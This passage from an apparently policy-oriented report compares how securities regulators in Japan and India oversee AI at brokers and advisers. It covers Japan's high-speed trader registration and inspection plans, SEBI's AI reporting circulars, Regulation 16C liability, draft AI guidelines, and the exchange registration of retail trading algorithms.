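Participants expected AI agents to automate many financial processes and eventually to serve clients. One firm was building a single platform to list its agents, manage their permissions, monitor their performance and control their costs. The FSA reported this work but set no expectations for agents.

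In March 2026, the American online broker Public launched a service in which AI watches the market and carries out strategies that investors describe in words (Kashiwamura 2026, *AI エージェントは資産運用の「実行役」になれるのか*). Kashiwamura, a researcher at an institute in the Dai-ichi Life insurance group, thinks Japanese firms are still some way from offering this, because most keep a person between the AI and the client.

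*AI時代の金融商品取引規制* (2026), by 安野 of the same institute, covers how the law would treat such an agent, which depends largely on who makes each decision. If the agent proposes a trade and the client confirms it, the client has essentially made the decision. But if the client only tells the agent to keep 60% of the account in shares, and the agent chooses every trade, the broker might be giving advice, handling orders or managing the client's money under a discretionary mandate. Each of these has its own legal requirements. Discretionary management normally needs a separate registration, so a broker could unintentionally enter a new line of business by adding one feature to its app.

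### Registration of high-speed traders

Japan has one registration system that covers some automated trading. Parliament amended the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act in 2017, and since April 2018 high-speed traders have had to register with the authorities. The two main criteria are that a computer decides on the trades automatically and that the trader sends its orders by a method that shortens the usual transmission time. In practice, the trader uses a server in or next to the exchange's data centre, with a connection that other users' traffic can't slow down.

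The duty to register applies to traders not already registered under the Act, including firms that trade only with their own money. Brokers and fund managers declare their high-speed trading as part of their existing registration. New applicants must describe their business, trading systems and each strategy, and foreign firms need a representative or agent in Japan. Registered traders must manage their systems properly, keep records of their orders and trades, and report to the authorities every year. Brokers may not accept high-speed orders from unregistered traders, which makes the rule hard to evade. About 50 firms were registered in the early 2020s, most of them based abroad.

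The FSA's trading data is detailed enough for it to study a whole type of trading. In 2024 it applied neural networks to order and trade records for stock index futures and estimated how different high-speed strategies affected price swings. The FSA has no comparable data on chatbots.

The definition does not mention AI, so whether an AI trading system falls within it depends on the system's speed and connection. A hedge fund that lets a neural network trade from a server beside the exchange has to register. An agent that sells shares for a client through an ordinary broker's app also decides automatically, but it gains no special speed, so the client does not have to register. A fund manager's model that rebalances a portfolio once a day is also outside the definition, even if it moves far more money than the hedge fund does.

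The register therefore covers the fastest AI traders but misses nearly all the agents ordinary investors are likely to use. It also lists firms, whereas India registers individual algorithms. The FSA could widen the definition, but an agent's trading speed is a poor guide to the risk that it will misunderstand a client.

### What inspectors look for

The inspection plan of the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission for July 2026 to June 2027, *令和８事務年度 証券モニタリング基本方針* (2026), covers about 9,200 firms, with some counted more than once. The commission can't inspect them all in a year, so it chooses by risk, giving priority to firms that may have broken the law, firms whose business it can't understand from a distance, and firms whose products or handling of client assets need a closer look.

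Inspectors can recover deleted files and visit branches. If they find weak controls that have not yet caused harm, they can list the weaknesses in the inspection report as points to note, without the commission recommending a penalty. This would be an appropriate response to a broker that had never tested its advice chatbot.

But the plan mentions AI only as a tool for attackers and contains nothing specific on firms' own use of it. Inspectors will check whether firms' system controls keep up with frontier AI models that make advanced cyberattacks easier. The FSA and the Bank of Japan had already asked firms in May 2026 to prepare for this, with senior managers directly involved. Inspectors will also check whether firms explain complex products in a way that suits each client, including clients who are less used to digital services. At an online broker, this could easily involve reading chatbot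 logs.

In its priorities for July 2025 to June 2026, the FSA said it would encourage firms to try innovative technology. It reported the results of that year's monitoring to the brokers' association in June 2026. The results covered account security, call centres, governance and business models, but included no findings on brokers' use of AI.

At the same June meeting, however, the FSA introduced IOSCO's new supervisory toolkit. The FSA drew attention to whether firms giving investment advice have suitable human involvement, and asked the association to answer IOSCO's questions for the industry by 26 June. This is the best available indication of what Japanese inspectors may later ask about AI.

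Regulators can already act under existing law when a firm manages its computer systems poorly. In June 2026 the commission recommended action against the online broker moomoo Securities, partly for this reason, as Saito (2026), the commission's secretary-general, reported in a talk to the fund management industry. None of the recent cases in the talk, including this one, involved a firm's AI, but the duty to manage systems properly would also cover a broker that let a supplier replace its chatbot's model without any checks.

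### Whether to wait

The best argument for waiting is that early rules could have been badly wrong. If the FSA had based rules on its 2024 survey, it would have designed them for firms that used AI mainly to summarise and translate documents. Client services that use AI appeared a year later, and AI agents that trade may follow. New duties could also have discouraged the firms that the FSA already considered too timid about using AI.

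The FSA can also act fairly quickly once it sees a problem. After criminals stole login details and traded through many clients' accounts, the FSA revised its supervisory guidelines in October 2025 to strengthen authentication and have firms report such crimes. It then pressed brokers to require stronger logins by the end of June 2026. It could respond to an AI failure in the same way.

That example also shows the weakness of waiting, because clients lost money first. Those clients noticed that someone had traded in their accounts, but clients may not notice slightly unsuitable advice. Firms don't have to tell the FSA that they use a client chatbot, and the FSA's survey is now two years old, so the FSA could be waiting for evidence of harm that never reaches it.

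Waiting also has drawbacks for firms. Many asked the FSA how the rules apply, and on solicitation it answered that this depends on the case. A small broker may then drop an AI project, which is the result the FSA wanted to avoid.

安野 suggests a middle course in which the FSA would leave the Act mostly unchanged and write its expectations for AI into its supervisory guidelines and its principles on putting clients first. These expectations would cover disclosure of AI use, management of data and recommendation logic, conflicts of interest, continuous monitoring, human involvement in important decisions, explanations and audit records. Firms at the forum were already working on several of these, so the extra burden on them would probably be modest, and smaller firms would have a clearer idea of what the FSA expects.

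If each firm filed a short annual return listing its client-facing AI tools, the FSA would know which of some 9,200 firms let AI communicate with clients. Clearer guidelines alone would not provide that information, which inspectors could use to decide which firms to inspect. Small firms would have some extra paperwork, but much less than under an approval process or a full set of AI rules.

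## India: reporting and liability rules for AI in securities firms

India's securities regulator, SEBI, began requiring brokers to report on their AI systems in 2019, almost four years before the release of ChatGPT. Since February 2025, its regulations have also made every firm it regulates solely responsible for the AI it uses. Both rules are binding, unlike Japan's discussion paper, but neither specifies how a firm should test a chatbot or when a person should check its answers.

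SEBI proposed guidelines on those subjects in June 2025. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said on 15 November 2026 that SEBI would issue them soon, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Six days later, SEBI was still preparing them, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

### The 2019 reporting circulars

SEBI sent its first circular on AI, *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems*, to stockbrokers and depository participants (firms through which investors hold shares electronically) on 4 January 2019. It wanted an inventory of AI in Indian markets to prepare for future policy. Firms had also begun advertising automated advice as AI, and SEBI thought this could mislead investors about the benefits of systems that were mostly black boxes. Two more circulars that year extended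 the reporting duty to exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories, and to mutual funds. None of the three covers independent investment advisers or research analysts.

SEBI defined AI through a broad list of techniques that includes neural networks, decision trees, software that extracts information from text, and any system that uses feedback to improve its own parameters. Language models fit at least two of these categories, so SEBI didn't need to amend the circular when brokers started using them.

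The circular is narrower about which uses of the technology a firm must report. A broker has to report a system if the broker presents AI as part of a product offered to the public, or uses AI for compliance or management. A broker that added a neural network to its order-routing software without telling clients could argue that it had nothing to report.

For each system, the form asks for:

- its name, the date the firm started using it, and its area, such as order execution, advice, surveillance or checks on clients' identity;
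- whether it starts, routes or executes orders, manages portfolios, gives investment advice or detects cyberattacks;
- what the firm has claimed about the AI;
- whether the firm built it, a solution provider did, or they worked together;
- whether the firm's system audit covers it;
- how it works, and what safeguards prevent abnormal behaviour.

The Indian form covers much more than the SC's notification form in Malaysia, which has no field for the type of technology. But the Indian form has no fields for how many clients use the system, how often it is wrong, whether anyone has complained or who supplies it. SEBI could sometimes work out the supplier from the name firms give the tool, but two brokers might give different names to chatbots that run on the same language model.

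### Who files, and how late

Brokers file the form with their stock exchange, which combines the answers and sends them to SEBI. At first they filed within 15 days of the end of each quarter. In December 2023 the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) reduced the frequency after hearing from SEBI, as it explained in *Change in submission timeline for reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Brokers that use algorithmic trading software now file twice a year, and the rest file once.

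Any broker that has executed at least one trade in the period must file, and a broker that uses no AI must submit a nil return. A firm that belongs to several exchanges files only with NSE, which passes the answers on, according to NSE's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2026). NSE's 2024 circular of the same name set the penalty for missing the deadline at Rs 10,000 (roughly US$100). NSE now refers brokers to a separate circular on penalties.

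The nil return lets the exchange distinguish a broker that reports having no AI from one that forgot to answer. It can still be wrong, because a compliance officer who doesn't know that the marketing team uses a language model will submit one in good faith.

With less frequent reporting, SEBI receives much older information. A broker without algorithmic trading software that launched a client chatbot on 2 April 2026 doesn't have to report it until 15 April 2027, instead of 15 July 2026 under the original timetable. SEBI might first learn of the chatbot from a client's complaint. Malaysian brokers must notify their regulator before launching a major service, but Malaysia has no regular return that would also cover smaller tools.

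### What became of the data

In December 2024, SEBI used the returns in a board paper, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, to support its proposal on liability. The paper listed each type of firm's main uses of AI. Brokers and depository participants used it mainly for surveillance, order execution, identity checks and anti-money-laundering measures. Mutual funds also used it for customer service, including chatbots, and for grouping customers.

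The paper doesn't give the number of firms that reported AI, the number of systems, or the share of nil returns, and SEBI does not appear to have published them elsewhere. These figures would be much better evidence of adoption than the voluntary surveys in Japan or the Hong Kong survey of 20 large institutions, because every active broker must file a return.

Six months after the list, SEBI published another account of how brokers used AI, based on presentations by market participants. It included chatbots, product recommendations and estimates of which clients were likely to buy a product, none of which was on the list from the returns. SEBI called the earlier list indicative, so it may have left them out. Or brokers may have reported their compliance tools more carefully than their client-facing tools. If outsiders had totals for each area, they could tell which explanation was right.

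### Sole responsibility since February 2025

SEBI published its liability proposal on 13 November 2024, and the rule took effect on 10 February 2025. SEBI told its board that the rule should make firms more serious about how they deploy AI. It removed public comments from the published board paper as confidential, so the paper doesn't show who objected or why.

The rule is regulation 16C of SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008*. A firm that uses AI, whether it designed the tool or got it from a supplier, is solely responsible for:

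- keeping the data of investors and other stakeholders private, secure and intact, including any data it holds on someone else's behalf;
- the output of the tools that it "relies upon or deals with";
- compliance with the law.

The rule applies at any scale of use, so it covers a trial with 50 clients as well as a full launch. It also covers AI used for "other business purposes", a phrase that is not in the 2019 circular. The broker with the neural network in its order router may have nothing to report, but it is still responsible for what the router does.

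SEBI made parallel changes to the rules for exchanges and depositories, and the law firm Fox Mandal lists the same three responsibilities under those rules. Pandey repeated the principle in August 2026, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026).

Unlike the guidance from Hong Kong's SFC, Regulation 16C prescribes no steps for brokers to take when they use AI. For a high-risk chatbot, the SFC's steps include testing it with differently worded questions and having a person check its advice. If the chatbot still gives bad advice, the broker can show that it took those steps. An Indian broker has more freedom in how it runs its AI but can't point to a list that it has followed.

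Suppose a broker buys an advice tool that recommends a risky small-company fund to 300 people close to retirement. Another SEBI regulation already bars a firm from recommending a security to a client who may rely on the advice unless the firm has reasonable grounds to believe the recommendation is suitable. Regulation 16C treats the tool's output as the broker's own, so the broker cannot defend the recommendation by saying that the supplier's model chose the fund.

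Regulation 16C is less clear about a broker that tested the tool thoroughly and made a mistake that was hard to foresee. On a narrow reading, the regulation only treats the tool's output as if a member of staff had produced it, and the ordinary rules decide whether there was a breach. The broker's tests would then be evidence that it had reasonable grounds. On a broad reading, the bad output is itself a breach, however careful the broker was. The text gives some support to the broad reading, since it lets SEBI act on a "violation" of the responsibility clause and has no exception for reasonable care. But every language model makes some mistakes, so on that reading every broker with a chatbot would eventually be in breach. The narrow reading seems more workable, and SEBI can choose when to act under either reading.

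Regulation 16C doesn't settle who compensates the 300 clients either. The word "solely" stops the broker from shifting responsibility to its supplier in front of SEBI, but the regulation doesn't entitle the clients to a particular sum, and they would have to use the usual complaint and dispute procedures. The broker could presumably try to recover its losses from the supplier if their contract allows it.

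If SEBI decides to act against the broker's registration, an official who took no part in the inspection or investigation sends it a notice. The broker has up to 21 days to reply and normally gets a hearing. The official then recommends a measure, the broker has up to 21 more days to respond, and a senior official decides. The possible measures are:

- a formal censure;
- a ban on new contracts or schemes;
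- a ban on an individual officer or branch;
- suspension or cancellation of the registration.

SEBI aims to finish each of the two stages within 120 days of the broker's reply or hearing, so a case that used all the time available would take more than nine months. SEBI imposes fines under separate powers in the SEBI Act.

Regulation 16C also applies to banks registered with SEBI, for example as custodians of securities. These banks also have to monitor the Reserve Bank of India's work on AI. In August 2025, its AI committee published seven principles and 26 recommendations for the financial sector, including that each firm have an AI policy approved by its board. The report did not itself bind banks.

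### What advisers and research analysts must tell clients

In December 2024, SEBI added a similar responsibility clause to its regulations for investment advisers and to those for research analysts. Guidelines that followed in January 2025 also require both groups to tell clients the extent to which they use AI in their services. They must do this when the client signs the agreement and again whenever more disclosure becomes necessary.

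Under this duty, an Indian adviser has to disclose the use of AI even if the client only ever talks to a person. If an adviser lets a model pick the funds and then presents them over the phone, the client should know about the model. Hong Kong's duty doesn't cover this case. The SFC wants a warning on any client interface that uses a language model, so that the client knows the replies come from a machine.

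The disclosure rule's weakness is the word "extent", which leaves room for very different levels of detail. One adviser might write that it "may use AI tools to support research", which is true of almost all advisers. Another might say that a model shortlists ten funds and a person picks three of them. The second statement is far more useful to a client deciding whether to pay for advice, but a compliance department has reason to prefer the first because it doesn't need updating when the firm changes how it uses AI.

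### The June 2025 consultation

SEBI published its draft principles, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*, on 20 June 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. A working group had studied rules in India and abroad, including guidance from IOSCO and Singapore, and heard from exchanges, brokers and mutual funds. The draft covers governance, disclosure, testing, fairness and data security.

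A firm would need a skilled internal team to oversee its AI and a senior manager with suitable technical knowledge to take responsibility for it. It would also need a fallback plan for when the AI fails, contracts that set out what suppliers must deliver, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct events in order. MAS and the SFC expect similar measures.

Under two of the governance proposals, SEBI would learn more than just that a system exists. Firms would have to share accuracy results for their models with SEBI periodically, and have people outside the development team audit their AI and send SEBI the findings. None of the other four regulators asks in its AI texts for regular figures on how well firms' models perform.

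SEBI didn't say how to measure accuracy. Suppose a surveillance model checks a million orders, of which 1,000 are attempts to manipulate prices. A model that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no manipulation. SEBI would need to ask how many of the 1,000 the model caught and how many honest orders it flagged by mistake. Accuracy is even harder to measure for a chatbot that discusses someone's pension. If each firm picked its own measure, SEBI would receive many high percentages that it could not compare.

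The disclosure principle would apply to AI that may directly affect clients, such as algorithmic trading, portfolio management, and advisory and support services. Firms would describe the product's purpose, risks, limits, fees, accuracy and data quality in language clients can understand. This is much more than investment advisers have to disclose now.

The testing principle would take the most work to follow. A firm would first test a model away from its live systems, in both normal and stressed markets. It would then run a shadow test, in which the new model receives real traffic but its answers have no effect. For example, a broker could give a new chatbot a month of clients' questions while staff kept answering them, then compare the replies. After launch, the firm would keep monitoring the model and would store its inputs and outputs for at least five years.

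SEBI also wanted outcomes to be explainable, traceable and repeatable. A broker can make a chatbot's replies traceable by storing each question, the reply and the model version. Repeatability is harder because a language model's answers to the same question vary, and the broker can't rerun the question on the old version if the supplier has withdrawn it.

A model should not favour one group of clients over another, and firms should look for bias in their data and train staff to recognise it. Firms would also need a clear policy for data privacy and security, and would report technical glitches and data breaches under existing rules.

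An annex lists further controls that firms may use or SEBI might require. Firms could report the names of their AI suppliers, which would fill the gap in the 2019 form, and SEBI could watch dominant suppliers more closely. The annex also lists human review of AI output, kill switches that shut a system down at once, and monitoring by exchanges for herding, in which many firms' models make the same trades at the same time.

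### Lighter treatment for internal tools

SEBI proposed a "regulatory lite" framework for AI that does not directly affect clients, such as internal compliance, surveillance and cybersecurity tools.

| What the firm would do | AI that may directly affect clients | Internal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a skilled team and document its models | Yes | Yes |
| Review models and send accuracy results to SEBI | Yes | Yes |
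| Follow the testing and record-keeping principle | Yes | Yes |
| Protect data and systems | Yes | Yes |
| Make a senior manager responsible for oversight | Yes | No |
| Set detailed terms with suppliers | Yes | No |
| Have independent audits and send SEBI the findings | Yes | Not listed |
| Keep full logs | Yes | No |
| Disclose the AI to clients | Yes | No |
| Check for unfair treatment and bias | Yes | No |

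Under the lighter framework, a broker using an AI tool to sort compliance emails would avoid the audits and full logs, but would still have to shadow-test the tool, store its inputs and outputs for five years and report its accuracy results to SEBI. MAS's guidelines in Singapore, which match controls to a risk rating, would probably require less.

Surveillance is a questionable example of an internal use because it can harm clients. If a surveillance model wrongly flags a client and the broker freezes the account, the client may be unable to sell in a falling market. A model that flags clients from one region or language group more often than others would harm those clients, yet the lighter framework drops bias checks, among other duties.

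The draft also mistakenly lists 5.1(n) among the governance points that would apply to internal AI, although the list ends at (m). It includes 5.1(i), on users' autonomy and sensitivity to different cultures, which seems irrelevant to internal tools such as software that detects hackers. If someone deleted an earlier item and didn't correct the letters, SEBI may have meant 5.1(h), on independent audits, and 5.1(m), on legal compliance. Firms with internal AI need SEBI to clarify this in the final text, because a duty to send it audit findings would add a lot of work.

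### Responses, and the guidelines still to come

Public comment from lawyers has been fairly supportive. *AI Roulette* (Dewan, 2026) argued that India needs tiered guidelines to gain AI's benefits in advice and compliance while containing opaque and potentially catastrophic risks. *SEBI's consultation paper and the winds of AI governance* (Avasarala and Kunhambu, 2025) linked the stronger push by sector regulators to India's lack of a comprehensive AI law. If that is right, SEBI can't leave general questions such as bias to another law, as a regulator in the European Union could. The experts in Business Today were more worried about retail investors losing money through algorithmic errors, biased recommendations and weak human oversight.

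Pandey's recent speeches suggest how the final text will differ from the draft. In October 2026 he said that SEBI was finalising a tiered framework with accountability standards, data controls, kill switches and human oversight (IANS, *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms*, 2026). *SEBI's Gift For Stock Brokers* (Rana, 2026) reported that SEBI would align the framework with IOSCO's AI toolkit. In November Pandey also mentioned mandatory disclosures and a human in the loop for critical decisions. The annex to the 2025 draft listed kill switches and human review only as possible measures, so SEBI seems to have moved them into the main requirements.

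Much will depend on what counts as a critical decision. If every personal recommendation is critical, Indian brokers will face the same problem as Hong Kong brokers, whose staff can't check thousands of chatbot replies a day. If only large trades or changes to a whole portfolio are critical, staff could realistically check them, but many small pieces of bad advice would go unchecked.

To help smaller firms, SEBI is also exploring a sandbox for testing AI tools, and a committee is studying whether market participants could jointly build a domestically governed AI model. Pandey said this work was at an early stage, according to Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (2026). A shared model could spare a small broker from negotiating with a large foreign supplier over access to test results. But it would also concentrate risk, which the 2025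 draft sought to avoid by encouraging firms to use several suppliers.

### System audits and inspections

The exchanges do much of the routine checking of brokers. Under NSE's *System Audit of Trading Members* (2026), brokers had to have their computer systems audited for the period to 31 March 2026 and send NSE the report. According to *System audit of trading members* (2025), a summary of NSE's rules for the previous half-year, the auditor must come from NSE's approved panel. Brokers file an audit plan, a preliminary report and a report on what they fixed. NSE also records the auditor's location during visits, presumably to catch audits that never took place. Under an older circular, NSE could disable a broker until it submitted its report.

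SEBI linked these audits to AI in 2019. The broker states on its AI form whether the audit covers the system. In its combined report to SEBI, the exchange then records whether the audit complied with SEBI's circular, whether the auditor made adverse comments, and whether the exchange inspected the broker in the past year and found irregularities. SEBI can therefore look for AI systems with poor audits at brokers that the exchange has not inspected in the past year. This is a sensible way to choose firms to inspect, and neither Singapore's nor Hong Kong's AI guidance provides an equivalent list.

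The audits were designed for trading systems. *System audit of stockbrokers trading members* (2025) summarises the checklist of BSE, India's other main stock exchange. The checklist includes approved software versions, strategy names, server locations and the tags that identify types of order. An auditor can compare all of these with the exchange's records. Judging whether a chatbot's advice suited a client takes different skills, and an auditor could report that the chatbot ran on approved servers without reading any of its conversations.

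SEBI's inspectors can examine a firm's electronic and telephone records, take statements from staff and enter its premises, or premises that someone else occupies on its behalf. They normally give notice, but can skip it if that is in investors' interest. SEBI can also appoint an auditor at the firm's expense. Inspectors could demand six months of chatbot logs, for example, and compare the advice with what the broker knew about each client. SEBI does not appear to have published findings from any such review.

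Rana reported that SEBI is combining its inspection portals into a single digital workflow. Business Standard reported that SEBI has expanded its use of AI to monitor intermediaries' advertisements and analyse compliance reports. If SEBI compared the advertisements with the 2019 returns, it could find brokers that advertise AI advice to the public but have filed a nil return.

Like the regulators in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, SEBI has responded to AI-driven security risks. On 5 May 2026 it issued an advisory about advanced AI tools that find software flaws, and NSE told all its brokers to comply, according to *Advisory on emerging advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools for vulnerability detection* (2026). The same month, SEBI introduced a structured process for responding to cyber incidents, with reports in a format that the FSB designed for financial firms. A broker whose chatbot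 leaked client records would clearly have to report the incident, but poor advice from a chatbot might not count as one, and the yearly AI return doesn't cover it.

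## India: registration of retail trading algorithms

SEBI learns about most AI systems from returns that brokers file months after launch. Its rule for software that trades on behalf of retail clients is much stricter, and requires an exchange to approve an algorithm before a broker can offer it. SEBI introduced this rule in its circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* of 4 February 2025. The circular does not mention AI, but it applies to any orders that come from automated logic, including those from an AI model that picks trades.

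### Brokers' interfaces and promises of profit

Large institutions in India could already trade by algorithm through direct connections to the exchanges. Retail clients began doing so through their brokers' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a client's software send orders to the broker automatically. Clients who couldn't write software could subscribe to strategies that other people had written.

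TradeTron was one such marketplace, where strategy creators charged subscribers a monthly fee, a share of the profits or both. SEBI's *Adjudication Order in the matter of TradeTron and other Algo Platforms* lists some of the claims on the site. One strategy was advertised as earning a fixed profit of Rs 1,666 a day, and another as "Super Super Strategy Huge Profits No Tension".

In September 2022 SEBI gave brokers seven days to end their association with any platform that cited past or expected returns. SEBI later found that 119 brokers' APIs had been connected to TradeTron and that 97 of those brokers had handled trades through it. Only five had asked TradeTron to disconnect them, and not until July or August 2023.

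The 2022 rule dealt with advertising and gave exchanges no way to identify the strategy behind an order. SEBI had been considering wider controls since a discussion paper in December 2021. Rediff (2025) reported that the TradeTron episode prompted SEBI to strengthen the framework.

### One algorithm from application to order

A small company might sell a strategy that buys index futures when their 20-day average price rises above the 50-day average and sells them when it falls below.

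The company must first be empanelled, or placed on an exchange's list of approved algorithm providers. NSE evaluates applicants' background, infrastructure and systems. The company must also declare any cyber or serious technical incidents from the previous three years. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that the company can make this declaration on its own letterhead, without an auditor.

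SEBI made the broker the principal and the algorithm provider its agent, so clients take complaints about a strategy to the broker. Brokers may work only with empanelled providers and must do their own checks on them. Empanelment does not bring a provider under SEBI's regulation. Brokers can share fees with a provider but must tell the client about all charges.

Next, the broker asks the exchange for permission to offer the algorithm. The exchange tests it in a simulation, under a procedure that every exchange has to write, and sets its own deadlines for a decision, with a faster track for simple types. SEBI does not ask the exchange to judge whether the strategy makes money, although a client could easily assume that an approved algorithm has passed such a test.

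The exchange gives each approved algorithm a unique identifier, which every order from the algorithm must carry. NSE orders also carry a code for the route they took. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025), the code for an order from a client's API starts with twelve 4s, and the next digit marks it as algorithmic. NSE checks that orders marked as algorithmic have a valid registered identifier, sends each broker a list of mismatches at the end of the day, and charges a penalty for them.

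The company's strategy must run on the broker's servers, which NSE considers central to the broker's control over risk. The strategy can't use market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so every order needs a price limit. The company and the broker must take part in monthly mock trading sessions.

If a strategy goes wrong, the exchange can use a kill switch to block all orders carrying the strategy's identifier, while the broker's other clients continue trading. SEBI calls the switch the last level of defence and expects it to trip automatically when preset conditions are met. It suits faults that send thousands of orders in a minute, but would probably never trip for a strategy that loses a little of its clients' money every day through orderly trades.

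### Clients who write their own software

Clients who write their own algorithms don't have to register them unless they send orders quickly. SEBI left the threshold to an industry forum working with the exchanges, and the standards NSE published in May 2025 set it at 10 orders per second on each exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors. The broker Zerodha interprets the limit more generously in *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), applying it separately to each market segment, such as shares or derivatives, on each exchange.

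Below the threshold, the client's orders still count as algorithmic and carry a standard tag, so NSE can tell that software sent them but cannot match them to a registered strategy. Above the threshold, the client registers the algorithm through the broker and can share it only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

One person trading at the threshold of ten orders a second would place 225,000 orders over NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours. A threshold this high protects the exchange's systems from floods of orders but does little to protect clients from their own bad software. Zerodha's *NSE's new algo trading circular* (2025) points out that companies that sell strategies must register every one, however slowly it trades.

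Clients who use their own software face tighter access rules. They need a personal API key, a two-step login and a fixed internet address (static IP) that the broker has approved in advance. They can change the address no more than once a week, and the broker must log out every API session daily. The broker should be able to trace suspicious orders to one person and one connection.

Sellers of strategies could use the exemption to avoid registration by having their customers classed as "tech-savvy" investors who write their own code. The customers would then send the orders from their own addresses. NSE warned brokers and providers against this in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must get a signed undertaking from each client classed this way, in which the client confirms eligibility and gives up the exchange's grievance procedure for losses caused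 by the algorithm's logic.

It is fair to ask programmers to accept losses from bugs in their own code. But a customer who buys a ready-made strategy and signs the form without understanding it also loses the grievance procedure, even though the rules are meant to protect such customers. The penalty for a missing undertaking is also small, at Rs 5,000 (roughly US$55) per client up to a maximum of Rs 100,000, so a broker with 500 missing undertakings pays no more than one with 20.

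### Disclosed and undisclosed logic

SEBI classifies algorithms as white box or black box. Users of a white box algorithm can see and understand its rules and could reproduce its results. The moving-average strategy is a white box if the company publishes its rule, because a client could then check every trade against a price chart. If the company keeps the rule secret, the strategy is a black box.

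The provider of a black box algorithm must register with SEBI as a research analyst, the category for people who publish opinions on securities, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. The circular gives no reason for using this category, but a client who cannot see an algorithm's rules is relying on the provider's opinion of what to buy, much like a subscriber to share tips. Registration also puts the provider under SEBI's direct supervision, including its AI rules for research analysts.

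The research report may be less useful than it sounds, because the provider only has to confirm to the exchanges that it exists. Nobody outside the company needs to read it unless an inspector asks for it.

| Algorithm | Exchange registration | Who answers for it | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own, up to 10 orders per second | No | The client, for losses from its logic | No filing |
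| Client's own, above 10 orders per second | Yes, through the broker | The client, for losses from its logic | Broker seeks approval |
| Provider's white box | Yes, at any speed | The broker, with the provider as its agent | Broker seeks approval |
| Provider's black box | Yes, at any speed | The broker, with a provider that is also a research analyst | Fresh registration and a new research report |

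### A language model that picks trades

NSE defines automated trading as trading with software that generates orders and sends them to the exchange without manual entry. Using a language model that only suggests a share is therefore not algorithmic trading if the client types in the order.

An app in which the model fills in the order and the client taps "confirm" is harder to classify. NSE's code for ordinary web and mobile orders is for front ends that capture only manual entry of every detail, including the share, the quantity and the price. On a literal reading, this excludes an order the model filled in, even though the client approved it.

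The case is clearer if a company sells a service in which the model chooses and places the trades itself. The service needs registration at any speed, and it is almost certainly a black box because SEBI requires a white box's logic to be both disclosed and replicable. Even if the company published its full instructions to the model, users couldn't see why the model preferred one bank's shares to another's, and the model might choose differently if they asked again.

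If the language model only writes the trading rule, the algorithm should count as a white box. For example, a client might type "buy when the price drops 5% in a week, and sell after a 10% gain", and the model could turn this into a short program that runs the same way every time. The program does the trading, and anyone who reads it can see its logic.

Clients who connect a language model to their own account would normally avoid registration, because a model that makes one decision a minute stays far below 10 orders a second. However, static IP access is for investors who develop algorithms using programming knowledge, and it isn't clear whether someone who had a language model write all the code qualifies.

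NSE also requires all of a provider's strategies to run on the broker's servers, but many companies use language models that run on the developer's computers and are accessed over the internet. A provider could put its program on the broker's server and have it call the outside model for each decision. That might satisfy the wording of the rule, but the broker would not control the model that picks the trades. A provider that installed a freely downloadable model on the broker's server would clearly comply.

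Under SEBI's circular, any change in the logic of a black box makes it a new algorithm, which needs its own registration and research report. If the developer replaces the model, the service could buy what it would previously have sold, even if the provider leaves its own program and instructions unchanged. The sensible reading is that the service's logic has changed, so the provider should stop trading until the exchange has registered the new version.

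But the provider may not know that the model has changed, like a Malaysian broker whose supplier replaces a chatbot's model without warning. The code the exchange tested stays the same, and the orders carry the same identifier. A careful provider would use a fixed version of the model, and regulation 16C gives the broker good reason to insist on this.

The rule on changes is clearer than Malaysia's, where a broker has to decide whether a new model is a "major" enhancement, but it is burdensome. A provider that retrained its model every weekend would need 52 registrations a year, and even a correction that made the model safer would have to wait for registration. Providers will probably update less often and combine several changes into one application. SEBI could set a more practical test in the AI guidelines it is still preparing, for example by exempting updates that leave the model's decisions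 nearly unchanged on a standard set of past market data.

### Postponements

SEBI wanted the industry standards by 1 April 2025 and the whole system in force by 1 August. SEBI (2025) extended the first deadline on the day the standards were due, and NSE published them on 5 May. The exchanges issued the detailed operating rules on 22 July, ten days before the start date. Brokers and providers asked for more time, and SEBI moved the start to 1 October.

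The exchanges then changed some of the rules in the second half of September, and most brokers told SEBI they could not adapt their systems in time. In a circular of 30 September, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready start the next day and gave the others a series of deadlines:

- by 31 October 2025, apply to register their retail algorithm products and at least one strategy;
- by 30 November, complete registration of the products and a few strategies;
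- by 3 January 2026, take part in a mock session with the finished system.

Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail clients for API trading from 5 January 2026. The full framework has applied to every broker since 1 April 2026, eight months later than planned. SEBI agreed to each delay but kept the main duties. The exchanges were partly responsible for the delays, since brokers could hardly build systems to follow rules that were still changing two weeks before the start.

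### Providers, penalties and the brokers' objection

NSE had provisionally empanelled at least 12 providers by the end of July 2026. Nine were empanelled for white box algorithms only, one for black box only and two for both. NSE publishes the list, but neither it nor SEBI appears to have published the number of registered algorithms, the number of complaints, or how often an exchange has used the kill switch. Without those figures, it isn't possible to say whether retail clients are losing less money than before.

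NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025), a circular dated 25 November, lists Neutrino Trading, the company that runs TradeTron's operations in India, as an empanelled white box provider. SEBI was still pursuing brokers over their links with TradeTron at the time. The two actions don't necessarily conflict, because the system is meant to bring such platforms under an exchange's control. But TradeTron can no longer be an open marketplace for secret strategies, because NSE's FAQ bars a provider from hosting black box algorithms for several outside research analysts.

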